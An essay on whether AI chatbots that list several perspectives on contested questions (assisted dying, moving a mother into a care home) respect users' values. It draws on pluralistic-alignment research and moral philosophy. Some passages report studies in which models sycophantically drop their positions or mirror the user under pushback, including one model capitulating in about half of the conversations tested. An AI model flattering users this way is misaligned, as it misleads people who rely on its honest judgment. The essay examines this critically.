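# Does presenting users with multiple perspectives respect diverse values?

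## What a multi-perspective answer is

A multi-perspective answer sets out several views on a question without choosing between them. AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer contested moral and political questions this way. The practice has defenders among researchers in pluralistic alignment, which studies how AI systems can serve people with different values. They call the aim of including every reasonable view Overton pluralism, and they argue that this is fairer than having the model pick one view for everybody. There are two main doubts about that argument. One is that a list leaves readers with the burden of judgment, which is the work of deciding what to believe or do and the responsibility for that decision, and some readers may not want this burden or be able to handle it. The other is that somebody has to choose and arrange the views,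 which may bring the designer's own values back in.

The examples throughout are a policy question, "Should assisted dying be legal?", and a personal one, "Should I move my mother into a care home?"

Legislators are almost evenly divided on the policy question. In September 2026 the British House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against letting adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, according to the Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026). An almost identical bill had passed by 23 votes the year before. Opponents feared pressure on vulnerable people, while supporters called the existing law cruel. The public holds more than two positions. In a poll reported in Fox's *Third of public back assisted dying law only with more palliative funding* (2026), a third of people wanted the law to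 change only if funding for end-of-life care rose too.

Many requests resemble the care-home question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimated from a random sample of a million conversations that roughly 6% sought advice on what the user personally should do. Someone who asks about a parent's care has to act on the answer, and the right course depends on the parent's health, money and wishes, which the model may know little about.

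A model could respond to either question in at least four ways. The sample answers below are illustrations.

| Kind of answer | Should assisted dying be legal? | Should I move my mother into a care home? |
|---|---|---|
| One view | Yes. A dying adult should be free to choose when to die, and safeguards can protect people at risk of pressure. | Yes. She needs more care than you can give her, and you can still visit most days. |
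| Several views | Some people think dying adults should have this choice. Others think it wrong to end a life, whatever the safeguards. Others would change the law only once care for the dying has more money. | Some families put safety first and choose a home. Others put a parent's wish to stay first and pay for help. Others give equal weight to the carer's own health and job. |
| A perspective the user picked | From a Catholic standpoint, deliberately ending a life is wrong, and good care is the right response to suffering. | If her independence matters most to you, try carers at home first and ask her what she would find hardest to give up. |
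| Refusal | I don't take part in political debates. | I can't advise on family decisions. Her doctor or a social worker may be able to help. |

The same model can produce several of these forms when instructed to. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT 5.4 answer 200 prompts on American political issues in favour, against, and in a balanced form. A balanced answer is a multi-perspective answer that gives two opposed sides equal space. In this experiment, each side got one short paragraph, and a closing sentence acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. A balanced answer on assisted dying would have no obvious place for the one third of the public whose support depends on funding.

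In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) rated refusing to answer a contested question as safe, clear and fair, but poor on usefulness and user control. They rated presenting all reasonable views as useful, fair and good for user control, but lower on clarity and safety. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments and are not based on measurements from users.

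### The formal definitions

The standard definitions come from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper that proposed a research agenda for pluralistic alignment. *Position* calls an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. Under this definition, there is a correct answer to whether Belgium allows assisted dying, but not to whether Britain should allow it.

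An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Either condition is enough, so a view can qualify because it is popular, even without any evidence, or because it has some evidence, even with hardly any supporters. Designers may add other restrictions, for example on grounds of safety.

The set of all reasonable answers to the question is its window:

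W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

The name generalises the Overton window of political science, the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If M(x) stands for what a model M outputs when it receives the question, the model is Overton-pluralistic when

M(x) = W(x).

The output may be a set of separate answers or a single text that combines them. Because the condition is an equality, a model fails it by either leaving out a reasonable view or including an unreasonable one.

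In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure pluralism as the share of views in the window that a response covers. On a question about gun control, they found six distinct viewpoints among their American participants. A response that represented only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33, even if most participants held one of the two, because every view counts equally. A second version of the score weights each view by its number of holders, and would give the same response about 0.66. Both versions penalize only omissions, so adding an unreasonable view to a response would not lower its score.

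The definitions fit the policy question better than the personal one. A pollster can ask the public about assisted dying, but no significant part of the population has an opinion about this particular mother. A survey could still find how people rank safety, independence and family duty in general. So unless the user gives details, a list of views on her question is likely to be a list of general considerations. Sorensen and colleagues nonetheless name advice-giving as a main use for Overton pluralism.

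Definitions vary. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, counts a response as Overton-pluralistic if it discusses values on both sides before recommending one of them. Models averaged 0.86 out of 1 on this test. Such a response is not a multi-perspective answer in the sense used here, because it makes a choice, so a high score is not evidence that models leave the decision to the user.

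Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective. Formally, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, such as a religion, a political school or a particular value, and its response must be consistent with a or follow from it. The Catholic answer in the table is an example. A change in the output doesn't show that the answer is faithful. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can respond to a demographic label with stereotypes, and that only a comparison with what members of the group think would reveal this. Somebody also has to decide which perspectives a user may pick.

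A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, across many responses, it gives each answer about as often as people in that population would. Suppose half of them would say yes to assisted dying, 30% no, and 20% only with more funding. A model asked the question a thousand times should say yes about 500 times, no about 300 times, and give the conditional answer about 200 times. Each user would still read only one view. The approach also needs a reference population, and it is unclear who that should be for a chatbot used worldwide. For many open-ended questions, there may be no data on how people would answer.

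A model can do well on one of these aims and badly on another. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training, in which developers tune a model towards responses that people prefer. After training, almost all the models matched the distribution of human survey answers less closely. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where zero is a perfect match. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* suggests a more favourable reading of such losses in variety. In that analysis, alignment removed irrelevant and unhelpful content and produced longer responses, each combining material that the original model had spread over several samples. Models may therefore list several views partly because they were trained to give responses that people like.

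Of the three aims, Overton pluralism is the least tested against human data. Wu and Bodhwani searched the literature up to October 2026 for work that stated both its aim and the people whose views defined success. They found four such uses of Overton pluralism, compared with 16 of steerable and 18 of distributional pluralism. None of the four covered countries or groups within a population separately.

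### The case for listing views and its limits

Sorensen and colleagues give two main reasons for Overton pluralism. First, when a question has many reasonable answers, a model that gives only one may have chosen it arbitrarily or because of a bias, and earlier research had found that models' confident but inconsistent advice affected users' later judgments. Second, seeing several views together encourages users to deliberate instead of judging spontaneously. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) added that such answers acknowledge uncertainty and prevent sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe.

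The argument from arbitrariness is convincing but limited. If a model would tell one user yes and the next no about the same mother, neither user has much reason to follow its answer. But a model that consistently gave one view, with its reasons, would avoid at least part of this objection. The claim about deliberation is a prediction about readers, and the 2024 paper includes no experiment on them.

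A list of perspectives protects against sycophancy only if the model keeps to it throughout the conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a model can cover the whole range of views across its users while mirroring each user's own opinion. This objection is weaker against a model that puts the whole window into every answer, as the formal definition requires, but it becomes stronger once the user replies. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of personal-guidance conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. A daughter who receives three views on care homes and replies that she has already made up her mind may find that the model drops the other two.

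Sorensen and colleagues concede several limits. The window is hard to define, and having experts define it is hard to do at scale. A badly drawn window can produce false balance, where views are presented as equally supported when they are not. They suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has, but note that models struggled to do this. The approach also needs long answers. They accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral and claim only that it can be a fairer way to respond.

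Fisher and colleagues, a group that includes Sorensen, go further and argue that neutrality is impossible in principle, because the ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, and a moderate position between left and right is still a political position. They also warn that an answer with many views can become wordy enough to overload the reader. If they are right about neutrality, a list's lack of it is no reason to prefer a single view, which isn't neutral either. The two should instead be compared by how far each departs from neutrality and in which direction.

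Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) raise a different objection in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*. They argue that Overton pluralism "treats plurality as a problem of listing" and so detaches views from the social positions that give rise to them. In their example, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different duties and accept different kinds of justification. This might matter in the care-home question, where "safety comes first" means one thing from a doctor and another from a brother who lives abroad, and the mother's own view surely isn't just one item among several. Ratto and colleagues would label each view with the role behind it, but they have not yet tested whether this helps users, and somebody would still have to choose the roles.

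### What respecting diverse values could mean

The claim that multi-perspective answers respect diverse values could mean that an answer includes the reader's view, states that view as its holders would, does not steer the reader towards any view, or helps the reader decide. An answer can do one of these and fail at another, so the following sections test them separately.

Inclusion is the easiest to achieve, but an answer can include a view in a form that its holders would disown. During the debate on the British bill, the leader of Catholics in England and Wales called it "wrong in principle". An answer that reduced the opposing case to worries about safeguards would include opposition to the bill but misstate his position, since better safeguards would not change his mind. Stray and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive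 form", which is a much higher standard than a mention. The coverage score of Poole-Dayan and colleagues falls between these two standards. It counts a view as covered when the people who hold it rate the response at least 4 out of 5, on average, for representing their perspective.

An answer can also include every view fairly and still steer readers through its order, its tone or the space it gives each side. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with ratings of political slant from another study, for seven models and 15 questions. Models with better coverage tended to come across as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). Seven models are too few to put much weight on this correlation, but the researchers plausibly suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

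Help with deciding is the hardest of the four to define, and Anthropic describes the meaning of good guidance from AI as an open question. Someone who asks about assisted dying may only want to understand the debate. The daughter has to act, and a complete and fair list of perspectives could leave her no closer to a decision. A plain recommendation might help her more, but it would also steer her.

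Readers may not separate these properties. Stray and colleagues asked participants about approval, bias, fairness, how well the response summarised the issue and whether it included their own view, and the ratings correlated strongly. They conclude that the questions all measure a single underlying attitude of approval. This may limit what surveys can show, but the four properties are still distinct. A reader may rate an answer as inclusive because she has never heard of the view it omits, and she may call it fair without noticing that the order of the arguments swayed her.

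## Philosophical arguments about choice, autonomy and who has to decide

Liberal thinkers have long held that people should settle questions of value for themselves, and defenders of multi-perspective answers can draw on that tradition. In a smaller body of work, writers argue that having a choice can make someone worse off. Hardly any of these arguments were about AI, so their relevance here depends largely on whether they still hold when the adviser is a chatbot and the alternatives are paragraphs in its answer.

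### The case for leaving the decision to the user

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who know only their own side of a question do not know even that side well. He thought they needed to hear the opposing arguments from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not just from a teacher who summarises and refutes them.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person is part author of their own life. This requires suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive and can decide little except when to eat and sleep. The man makes plenty of choices but isn't autonomous, because none of them affects how his life goes, and more choices of the same kind wouldn't change that.

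John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), explained that sincere and well-informed people go on disagreeing because the evidence is often complex, they give different weight to the same considerations, moral concepts are vague in borderline cases, and everyone judges from a different experience of life. He called these causes of disagreement the burdens of judgment. A list of views leaves its reader with a different burden, that of having to decide despite the disagreement.

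Put together, these ideas support the following argument.

1. On some questions of value, people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree.
2. Nobody understands such a question well without meeting the opposing views in a strong form.
3. Autonomous people settle such questions for themselves, from an adequate range of alternatives.
4. A model that gives only one view hides the alternatives and does some of the settling for the user.
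5. So on these questions a model should set out the reasonable views and leave the decision to the user.

Neither Mill nor Raz fully supports the argument that presenting multiple perspectives respects diverse values. Mill wanted people to hear views from those who believe them, rather than secondhand from a teacher, and a single model that presents every position in the same even tone is closer to the teacher. Raz was writing about the lives open to a person, not opinions about those lives. He also thought that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of worthwhile options, so his theory gives no reason to add a bad option to a list.

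Rawls argued that because reasonable people disagree, citizens should not use political power to impose a whole religious or moral outlook on one another through law. Nobody has to obey a chatbot, but the comparison has some force because of how widely AI is used. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Alignment* that more than a billion people use AI systems each month. One opinion repeated on that scale could narrow public debate in a way that a friend's opinion can't. But this worry about society as a whole does little to show that a recommendation wrongs the person who asked for it.

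The weakest step is the claim that a model must either list views or hide them, because it could also recommend something, give its reasons and mention the main alternative. In *Against the Right to Die*, a 1992 paper that he later revised, the philosopher David Velleman distinguishes two ways to value people's autonomy. One is to respect their capacity to reason, by acting towards them only on reasons that one could share with them. The other is to give them as many effective options as possible. Velleman points out that someone can do the first without giving anybody a decision to make. If he is right, an adviser who makes an honest recommendation and explains it can respect the listener's autonomy just as well as one who only lays out the options.

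The argument also assumes that the decision belongs to the user. This is harmless in the case of assisted dying, because every citizen may form an opinion on it. In the care-home case, the mother may have the strongest claim to decide. If she can still make her own decisions, an answer that leaves the choice to her daughter's values gives it to the wrong person.

### How having a choice can make someone worse off

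Gerald Dworkin argues in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982) that an extra option can leave people worse off. He is challenging the assumption, summarised in Pomona College's teaching notes *Dworkin on Choice*, that people who want the option benefit and everyone else can ignore it. Deciding takes time, effort and information. Once people know they have a choice, they become responsible for outcomes that would otherwise have been bad luck, and others can press them to choose "responsibly" and blame them if they don't. Schmidt (2025), in *Do We Have Too Much Choice?*, adds that people can regret the options they turned down, although the experimental evidence that large choice sets do harm is mixed.

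Velleman's examples show that these harms can arise even when people choose perfectly. A night cashier who can open the safe is a target for robbers, so he would prefer not to have the combination, even though he would know exactly when to use it. A union leader whose members have authorised a pay cut will probably have to concede one. A student who is offered extra tuition learns from the offer that she is falling behind. And someone who is invited to dinner can accept or decline, but can no longer be absent without having declined. Going may be better than declining but still worse than never having been invited.

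Velleman applies the last example to euthanasia. People ordinarily treat a patient's survival as a given. Once the patient has a recognised right to die, others will see her survival as something she has chosen, and they can ask her to justify it. Justifying it may be hard for someone who is ill and dependent, in a culture that admires independence, and among relatives who bear the burden of her care. She may also fear that if she can't explain herself, they will stop treating her as a reasonable person. This can happen even if nobody says anything, because she will guess what they think. She might then rationally choose to die, even though she would have been best off without the option.

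Velleman claims that the offer itself harms patients. He assumes throughout that they never make mistakes about what is good for them, so his argument is not paternalistic in the usual sense of protecting people from their own bad decisions.

Colburn (2019), in *The option of assisted dying is good for you*, defends nearly the opposite view. He cites the newspaper columnist Melanie Reid, who is largely paralysed and has written that knowing she could end her life is a great comfort and helps her to go on. Colburn argues that she would be trapped without this option, and that having it makes her decision to live voluntary. Reid's testimony shows that the harm Velleman describes is not universal, but not how common it is, and Velleman accepts that some patients will rightly welcome the option. *‘Alive by default’*, a later paper on Velleman's argument, concludes that assessing such burdens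 properly will take further research.

Schmidt objects more broadly to using cases like these against choice in general. Some people are worse off with some options at some moments, but it doesn't follow that a society would do better with fewer options. People change their minds over a lifetime, learn from trying things, and benefit from watching others live differently. This seems right about societies, but it is less helpful to someone designing a chatbot's answers, who has to decide what to say to one person on one occasion.

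### Whether the harms carry over to views in a text

Unlike a right to die, which gives patients a new option to accept or refuse, a list of views on care homes doesn't change what the daughter can do. It therefore avoids some of the harms of having a new option. Reading three opinions doesn't make her a target for robbers or weaken her position in an argument with her brother over who pays.

Velleman's main harm is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on new courses of action. For most of his paper he assumes that a right to die would change only how people see the patient's situation, and he thinks this is enough to hurt her. A text can also change how people see a situation. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to lift her mother safely out of the bath, and the answer includes a paragraph on families who decide that residential care is best for everyone. She may never have regarded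 looking after her mother at home as a choice. The paragraph makes it one, and may also suggest to her that she isn't coping, as the offer of tuition did to the student.

Presenting users with multiple perspectives is different. A daughter who asks "Should I move my mother into a care home?" already knows that she could, so a list of perspectives doesn't introduce the option. Conversations with chatbots are also usually private, which removes most of the social pressure that worries Velleman. That would change if, for example, a hospital gave families an AI-written list of options before a meeting, because a relative could then ask the daughter why she had rejected one of them.

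The effort and delay of deciding apply here in full. She has to read the views, work out which considerations apply to her mother and weigh them, while her mother stays where she is. She also bears responsibility for the choice, but the number of views has little to do with that. If she follows a recommendation and things go badly, she can at least say that the advice seemed sound, whereas a choice from a list is entirely hers. An answer that described one consideration and added "it's up to you" would leave her just as responsible. To this extent, the burden of judgment comes from the lack of advice, and shortening the list would not remove it.

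Presenting multiple perspectives can also benefit users. Schmidt holds that people gain freedom of choice when they find out what their options are and how to reach them. A daughter who learns from a list that some families combine home carers with short stays in a care home has found an option she can use. And if Colburn is right that an untaken option can comfort people, the view that a carer's own health matters might also comfort her, so that she feels less trapped even if she keeps her mother at home.

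### When the user wants advice

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that people often have good reasons to let someone else decide. They may be busy, lack the relevant knowledge, find the choice painful, or not want the responsibility. Sunstein regards insisting that such people choose for themselves as paternalistic because it overrides what they want, though its defenders usually present it as the alternative to paternalism. He still favours asking people to choose when their situations differ widely, when learning to choose is valuable in itself, or when those who would choose for them are ignorant or self-interested.

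These considerations point in both directions for the care-home question. Families differ widely, and a model given two sentences about the mother has far less information than her daughter. But the daughter may be exhausted, may have no experience of dementia or care fees, and may have asked because she has been unable to decide for months.

Letting the daughter choose the kind of answer deals with part of the problem. Schmidt argues that someone who may either decide for herself or ask an expert to decide has more freedom than someone who must decide. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own goals, from imposing goals on them. Velleman warns that such an offer can do harm, because asking people whether they would like an invitation puts them in much the same position as inviting them. That warning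 seems to have little force here, because asking the daughter "Would you like a recommendation, or an overview first?" implies nothing unwelcome about her, and her answer won't offend anyone.

Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, assumes that autonomy makes people's lives go better whether or not they value it. If so, a list of perspectives might be good even for a user who would rather have a single answer. But people who ask for advice don't give up their autonomy, because they can reject the advice, ask for the reasons behind it, or take it because the reasons convince them. Wall's assumption gives a stronger reason to offer a list when the user intends to do whatever the model says.

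In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that people should generally try to understand for themselves why something is right or wrong, rather than take someone else's word for it. She describes Eleanor, who has begun to wonder about eating meat. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes her. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she couldn't explain it to anyone or work out what to think about a similar case. Hills thinks this understanding is part of acting well.

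Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often ask for moral advice about difficult decisions and nobody thinks less of them for it. Someone who suspects that self-interest is distorting her judgment is wise to ask a person with nothing at stake. The daughter might be in this position, because care fees could use up her inheritance, or guilt could keep her from seeing that her mother is no longer safe.

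The two positions are closer in practice than they look. Hills's argument is a good objection to a bare verdict, but it doesn't support a bare list either, since the daughter could know that three positions exist without understanding why any of them might be right. A recommendation that comes with reasons gives her something to understand and argue with. It also lets her defer to a nurse on the factual part of her question, such as the risk of a fall, which hardly anyone objects to.

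Sliwa's argument depends on the adviser being trustworthy, and the daughter has much better evidence about her oldest friend than about a chatbot. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the use of AI as a case of delegation, in which one party acts on behalf of another who cannot fully observe it. The person delegating may be unable to judge the agent's abilities beforehand or to tell whether it served her interests, which can cause trouble even when both parties want the same thing. The daughter's difficulty in judging a chatbot is a reason for it to explain its reasoning and say what it doesn't know. It is a weaker reason for withholding a recommendation, because she has no better way to check whether a list of perspectives is fair.

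### The believer's objection

Suppose a Catholic who believes it is wrong for anyone to deliberately end a life asks whether assisted dying should be legal. She reads that some people think dying adults should have this choice, while others think it is wrong to end a life. She may feel that her position has already been rejected, because she holds it as a truth about killing and the answer presents it only as something some people believe.

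The complaint fails if the answer is read literally, because "Some people think it wrong to end a life" can be true even if ending a life is wrong. But readers usually assume that a speaker who knew the right answer would give it. An answer that lists her conviction beside two rivals without comment therefore suggests that nothing anyone knows could decide between them, and she disagrees with that.

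Some believers have a deeper complaint, similar to Velleman's point about the dinner invitation, that a list of options can turn a conviction into a choice. Charles Taylor described a similar change in *A Secular Age* (2007). He argued that belief in God, once almost impossible to avoid in Western societies, has become one option among others, and that this changes what it is like to believe, even for people whose faith is firm. For somebody who accepts the authority of her church, the question may not be hers to weigh. Raz's earlier work describes this well, since it holds that some reasons are reasons not to act on certain other considerations, however attractive. Asking her to weigh all considerations together misses the point of such reasons.

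The objection also applies outside religion. If the daughter once promised her mother never to put her in a home, she may be offended to read that "others put a parent's wish to stay first", as though keeping the promise were a matter of taste.

The pluralist has a good reply to much of this. Rawls insisted that reasonable disagreement does not imply that no view is true, or that nobody can know which one is. A list of perspectives can leave both questions open. The alternatives also treat believers worse on the whole, because a single answer for everybody would have to contradict either the Catholic or the many people who disagree with her, and she has no guarantee that it would match her view. If she wants to explore the question from within her faith, steerable pluralism lets her ask for that. Better wording would also remove some of the offence. She would recognise her view in an answer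 saying that, according to Catholic teaching, deliberately ending an innocent person's life is wrong for everyone, Catholic or not, so a law permitting it is unjust.

Changing the wording can't resolve the complaint about weighing. In *Political Liberalism: An Internal Critique* (1995), Leif Wenar argued that many religious doctrines reject Rawls's account of why people disagree, because they teach that the truth is plain to anyone who looks for it sincerely and that those who miss it do so through sin or prejudice. A believer of this kind can understand a list of perspectives perfectly well and still reject its premise that the question is open among reasonable people. An answer that satisfied her would have to treat the question as closed for everyone else too. The pluralist should admit that the format is not neutral towards her, but can still say that she has no right to a format that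 treats the question as settled against her neighbours. She can fairly demand an accurate statement of what she believes, including her belief that it holds for everybody.

### Proposals that ask for more than a list

Two papers from 2026 accept that representing different views is worthwhile but argue that it isn't enough. Vishwarupe and colleagues want disagreement to remain visible throughout a conversation. They say a model should mark the limits of any view it expresses and point out where the user's opinion conflicts with other reasonable ones. It should change its position only in response to new evidence, arguments or values, not merely because the user insists.

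They tested this with 198 short conversations in which a user stated a contested view to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, and then repeated it more forcefully without giving any new reason. The model moved towards the user in 73% of them. Human coders judged 18% of its changes of position to be principled and 49% to be plain capitulation. It did worst on interpersonal questions, the category closest to the daughter's question, and best where the user's claim could be checked against facts. The conversations were deliberately adversarial, so these figures do not estimate everyday behaviour.

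The paper itself raises the best replies to its proposal. Somebody has to decide which changes of mind count as principled, and the scoring rules favour explicit, evidence-based reasons, which could penalise people who argue from experience or oral tradition. Keeping disagreement visible also gives users more to interpret. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that this could shift responsibility onto people with little time or expertise instead of helping them to deliberate. Treating insistence as pressure is a related problem, because a user who says "just tell me what you would do" is asking for advice, not demanding agreement like one who says "just tell me I'm right". A model that responds to the request for advice by stating a view has not given in. The proposal is most convincing as a protection against flattery. If the daughter has already made up her mind, an honest adviser should still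 mention a serious objection once, but need not raise it every time she writes.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, are more worried about which views a list would include. They point out that AI companies publicly reject many widespread values. About 30% of adults worldwide, for example, believe that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. Overton pluralism would count a view this popular as reasonable unless designers added a restriction. Kazeev and Phan propose that every answer first meet a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, they think a model should present the range of reasonable views where no external standard shows one side to be right. Their examples of legitimate differences include how much a culture relies on family in old age, and they call advice that ignores such differences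 incompetent.

An obvious objection is that the floor reflects a particular culture, roughly that of the Western Enlightenment. The floor's defenders grant that any argument for it comes from within a tradition, but answer that each part can be checked against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably.

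This is a reasonable answer, but the floor excludes less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. Physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model that met the floor would have to report the evidence that it harms children, which would contradict a parent who believes that it does them good. But another parent could accept the evidence and care more about obedience. The floor wouldn't exclude that parent's view, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's own goal determine which results count. Ruling it out requires a moral judgment about how to treat children, which accuracy, honesty and lawfulness don't supply. The floor offers even less guidance on whether assisted dying should be legal, because that dispute is over what the law ought to be.

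The floor is useful for the daughter, though, because it means that a list of values can't replace telling her that her mother's falls are dangerous, or that the local authority might pay for some of the care.

### Respect and abandonment

Medicine has faced the same problem for decades. Schwartz and Ward (2004) describe a shift from doctors who told patients what to do to doctors who explain the likely advantages and drawbacks of each option and let the patient choose. They have no doubt that this greatly improved medical care, but they also write that it put a heavy responsibility on patients.

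Raz's later theory of authority suggests when such a transfer is appropriate. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he argued that people have reason to follow someone else's directive if they will act on the right reasons more reliably that way than by relying on their own judgment. This holds only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. He was writing about commands, but the test is useful for advice too. The daughter would do well to follow a specialist on whether her mother can safely be alone at night. But she has good reason to work out for herself what she owes her mother and how much of her own life she is prepared to give up, even if somebody else would judge these questions slightly better.

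Leaving the decision to her is respectful, then, when it is hers to make and depends on what she values. To make it, she also needs the relevant facts, some help in seeing how each consideration applies to her own family, and enough time to think. She must also be able to get a recommendation if she asks for one. She doesn't have to want one, and a user who says she only wants to understand the arguments should get the arguments.

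Offering the same list abandons the person asking when the adviser could have narrowed the choice and didn't. Suppose the daughter's mother leaves hospital on Friday. The daughter has explained what the doctors said, what her mother wants and what the family can afford, and she has asked the model what it would do. If these details clearly favour one course, three paragraphs on how different families see the matter don't answer her question. They also leave her to take the blame, which may suit the company that built the model. A better answer would tell her which option looks best, why, and what would change that assessment. If the details don't favour any course, the model should say so and name the missing fact or unsettled priority that stands in the way, so that she knows what she has to decide.

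## Where the designer's judgment enters a list of views

People can fairly expect a list of views to state theirs accurately, but the designer first has to decide whether to include it. The designer also decides which questions get a list, whose opinions count, which views to merge, how much space each view gets, how it is worded, and how the answer ends. Companies may make some of these choices deliberately and leave others to the training data.

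Assisted dying can serve as a worked example. Suppose a survey of British adults produced these shares, which are invented.

| View on assisted dying | Invented share |
|---|---|
| Legal, with few conditions | 38% |
| Legal only in terminal illness | 27% |
| Not until palliative care improves | 12% |
| Illegal, to protect vulnerable people | 13% |
| Illegal, because life is sacred | 7% |
| Not a matter for law | 3% |

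### Which questions get a list, and whose views count

A designer who has a model list several views on a question treats that question as open. Fisher and colleagues had to decide which questions were open when they tested several older models. They wanted direct answers about voting procedures and the rights in the UN's Declaration of Human Rights, and several views on matters of political opinion. They call these labels subjective, and the models differed in which questions they answered directly. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the questions about universal rights directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%. Whether Claude made a mistake depends on whether one thinks those rights are open to debate.

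Many disputed questions are partly factual. Whether assisted dying should be legal, for example, depends partly on how safeguards have worked in countries that allow it. A designer can present that evidence before the list of views or let each side present its own evidence, but letting each side present its own may make a factual dispute look like a difference in values.

Next, the designer has to choose a reference population. Wu and Bodhwani warn that figures for a whole population can hide large differences between groups. Suppose regular worshippers make up a fifth of the public, and 31% of them oppose assisted dying because life is sacred, compared with 1% of everyone else. The national share is then 0.2 × 31% + 0.8 × 1% = 7%, so the view is rare nationally even though it is common among worshippers. A designer could also give extra weight to disabled or terminally ill people, whom the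 law would affect most. Ratto and colleagues ask "what counts as reasonable, and for whom?", and the designer cannot answer the second half of that question with a survey.

The survey also limits what the designer can find. People can't choose a view that nobody offers them, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. If the pollster had offered only "legal" and "illegal", the 12% who want better palliative care first would have been counted under one of those two answers.

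### How much support a view needs

The formal definition of a reasonable view refers to "significant parts" of the population but gives no number. A 5% threshold keeps five of the six views, while a 10% threshold keeps four and drops the view that life is sacred, so a reader would not see the main religious argument. The definition also allows views with some evidence behind them, but it is unclear what would count as evidence that life is sacred.

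Length limits lead designers to include fewer views. Under the grading instructions in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), an answer fails if it ignores opposing mainstream perspectives without good reason, but two or more mainstream viewpoints are enough because of length constraints. An answer with one view for legalisation and one against could pass if the grader agreed that those were the mainstream views.

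The minimum can depend on the length of the list instead of being a fixed percentage. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares rules for choosing a few of the many opinions people submit to an online consultation. One of them, justified representation, comes from the theory of elections and sets the minimum this way. For n people and a list of k opinions, any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same opinion must include someone who approves an item on the list. With 100 people and four places, the minimum is 25. If everybody in the survey approves only their own view, the rule protects the two most popular views and leaves the other two places to the designer. The rule would protect the 7% who think life is sacred only if the list had at least 15 places, and the survey found only six views.

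A stricter rule requires every chosen opinion to represent about the same number of people. Hafid and colleagues added a condition against near-duplicates to this rule and found that this version gave the best compromise between proportional representation and diversity for lists of up to five opinions. No rule did best on every criterion, so choosing between them is another value judgment.

### Merging views and dividing the space

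If a designer merges the two "illegal" views before applying the threshold, the combined view has 20% support and passes a 10% cutoff. The verdict stays on the list, but a short summary of the reasons for it would probably mention vulnerable people, the more common concern, and leave out the belief that no safeguard could make the practice right.

Splitting views can do more damage. Suppose the 13% consist of 7% who fear pressure from relatives and 6% who distrust doctors' predictions of how long patients will live. If the designer lists these separately, no view in favour of a ban reaches 10%, and the answer omits the position of a fifth of the public. Where every listed view gets equal weight, however, Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting can increase a perspective's influence without any change in opinion.

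When a model merges opinions, it tends to represent unusual ones less well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 18 models summarised a thousand Americans' opinions on tariffs and another thousand on how AI had changed their lives. The summaries represented people less well if they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The gaps are small, and the scores came from an automated judge that agreed only moderately with human raters. But groups drawn at random differed by no more than 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

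The designer then has to divide the text among the views. The table shows the share that would go to people who want assisted dying to be illegal.

| Views kept | Space in proportion to support | Equal space per view | Two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five (5% threshold) | 21% | 40% | 50% |
| Four (10% threshold) | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| Four (both "illegal" views merged, then 10% threshold) | 21% | 25% | 50% |
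| Three (both "legal" views merged as well) | 21% | 33% | 50% |

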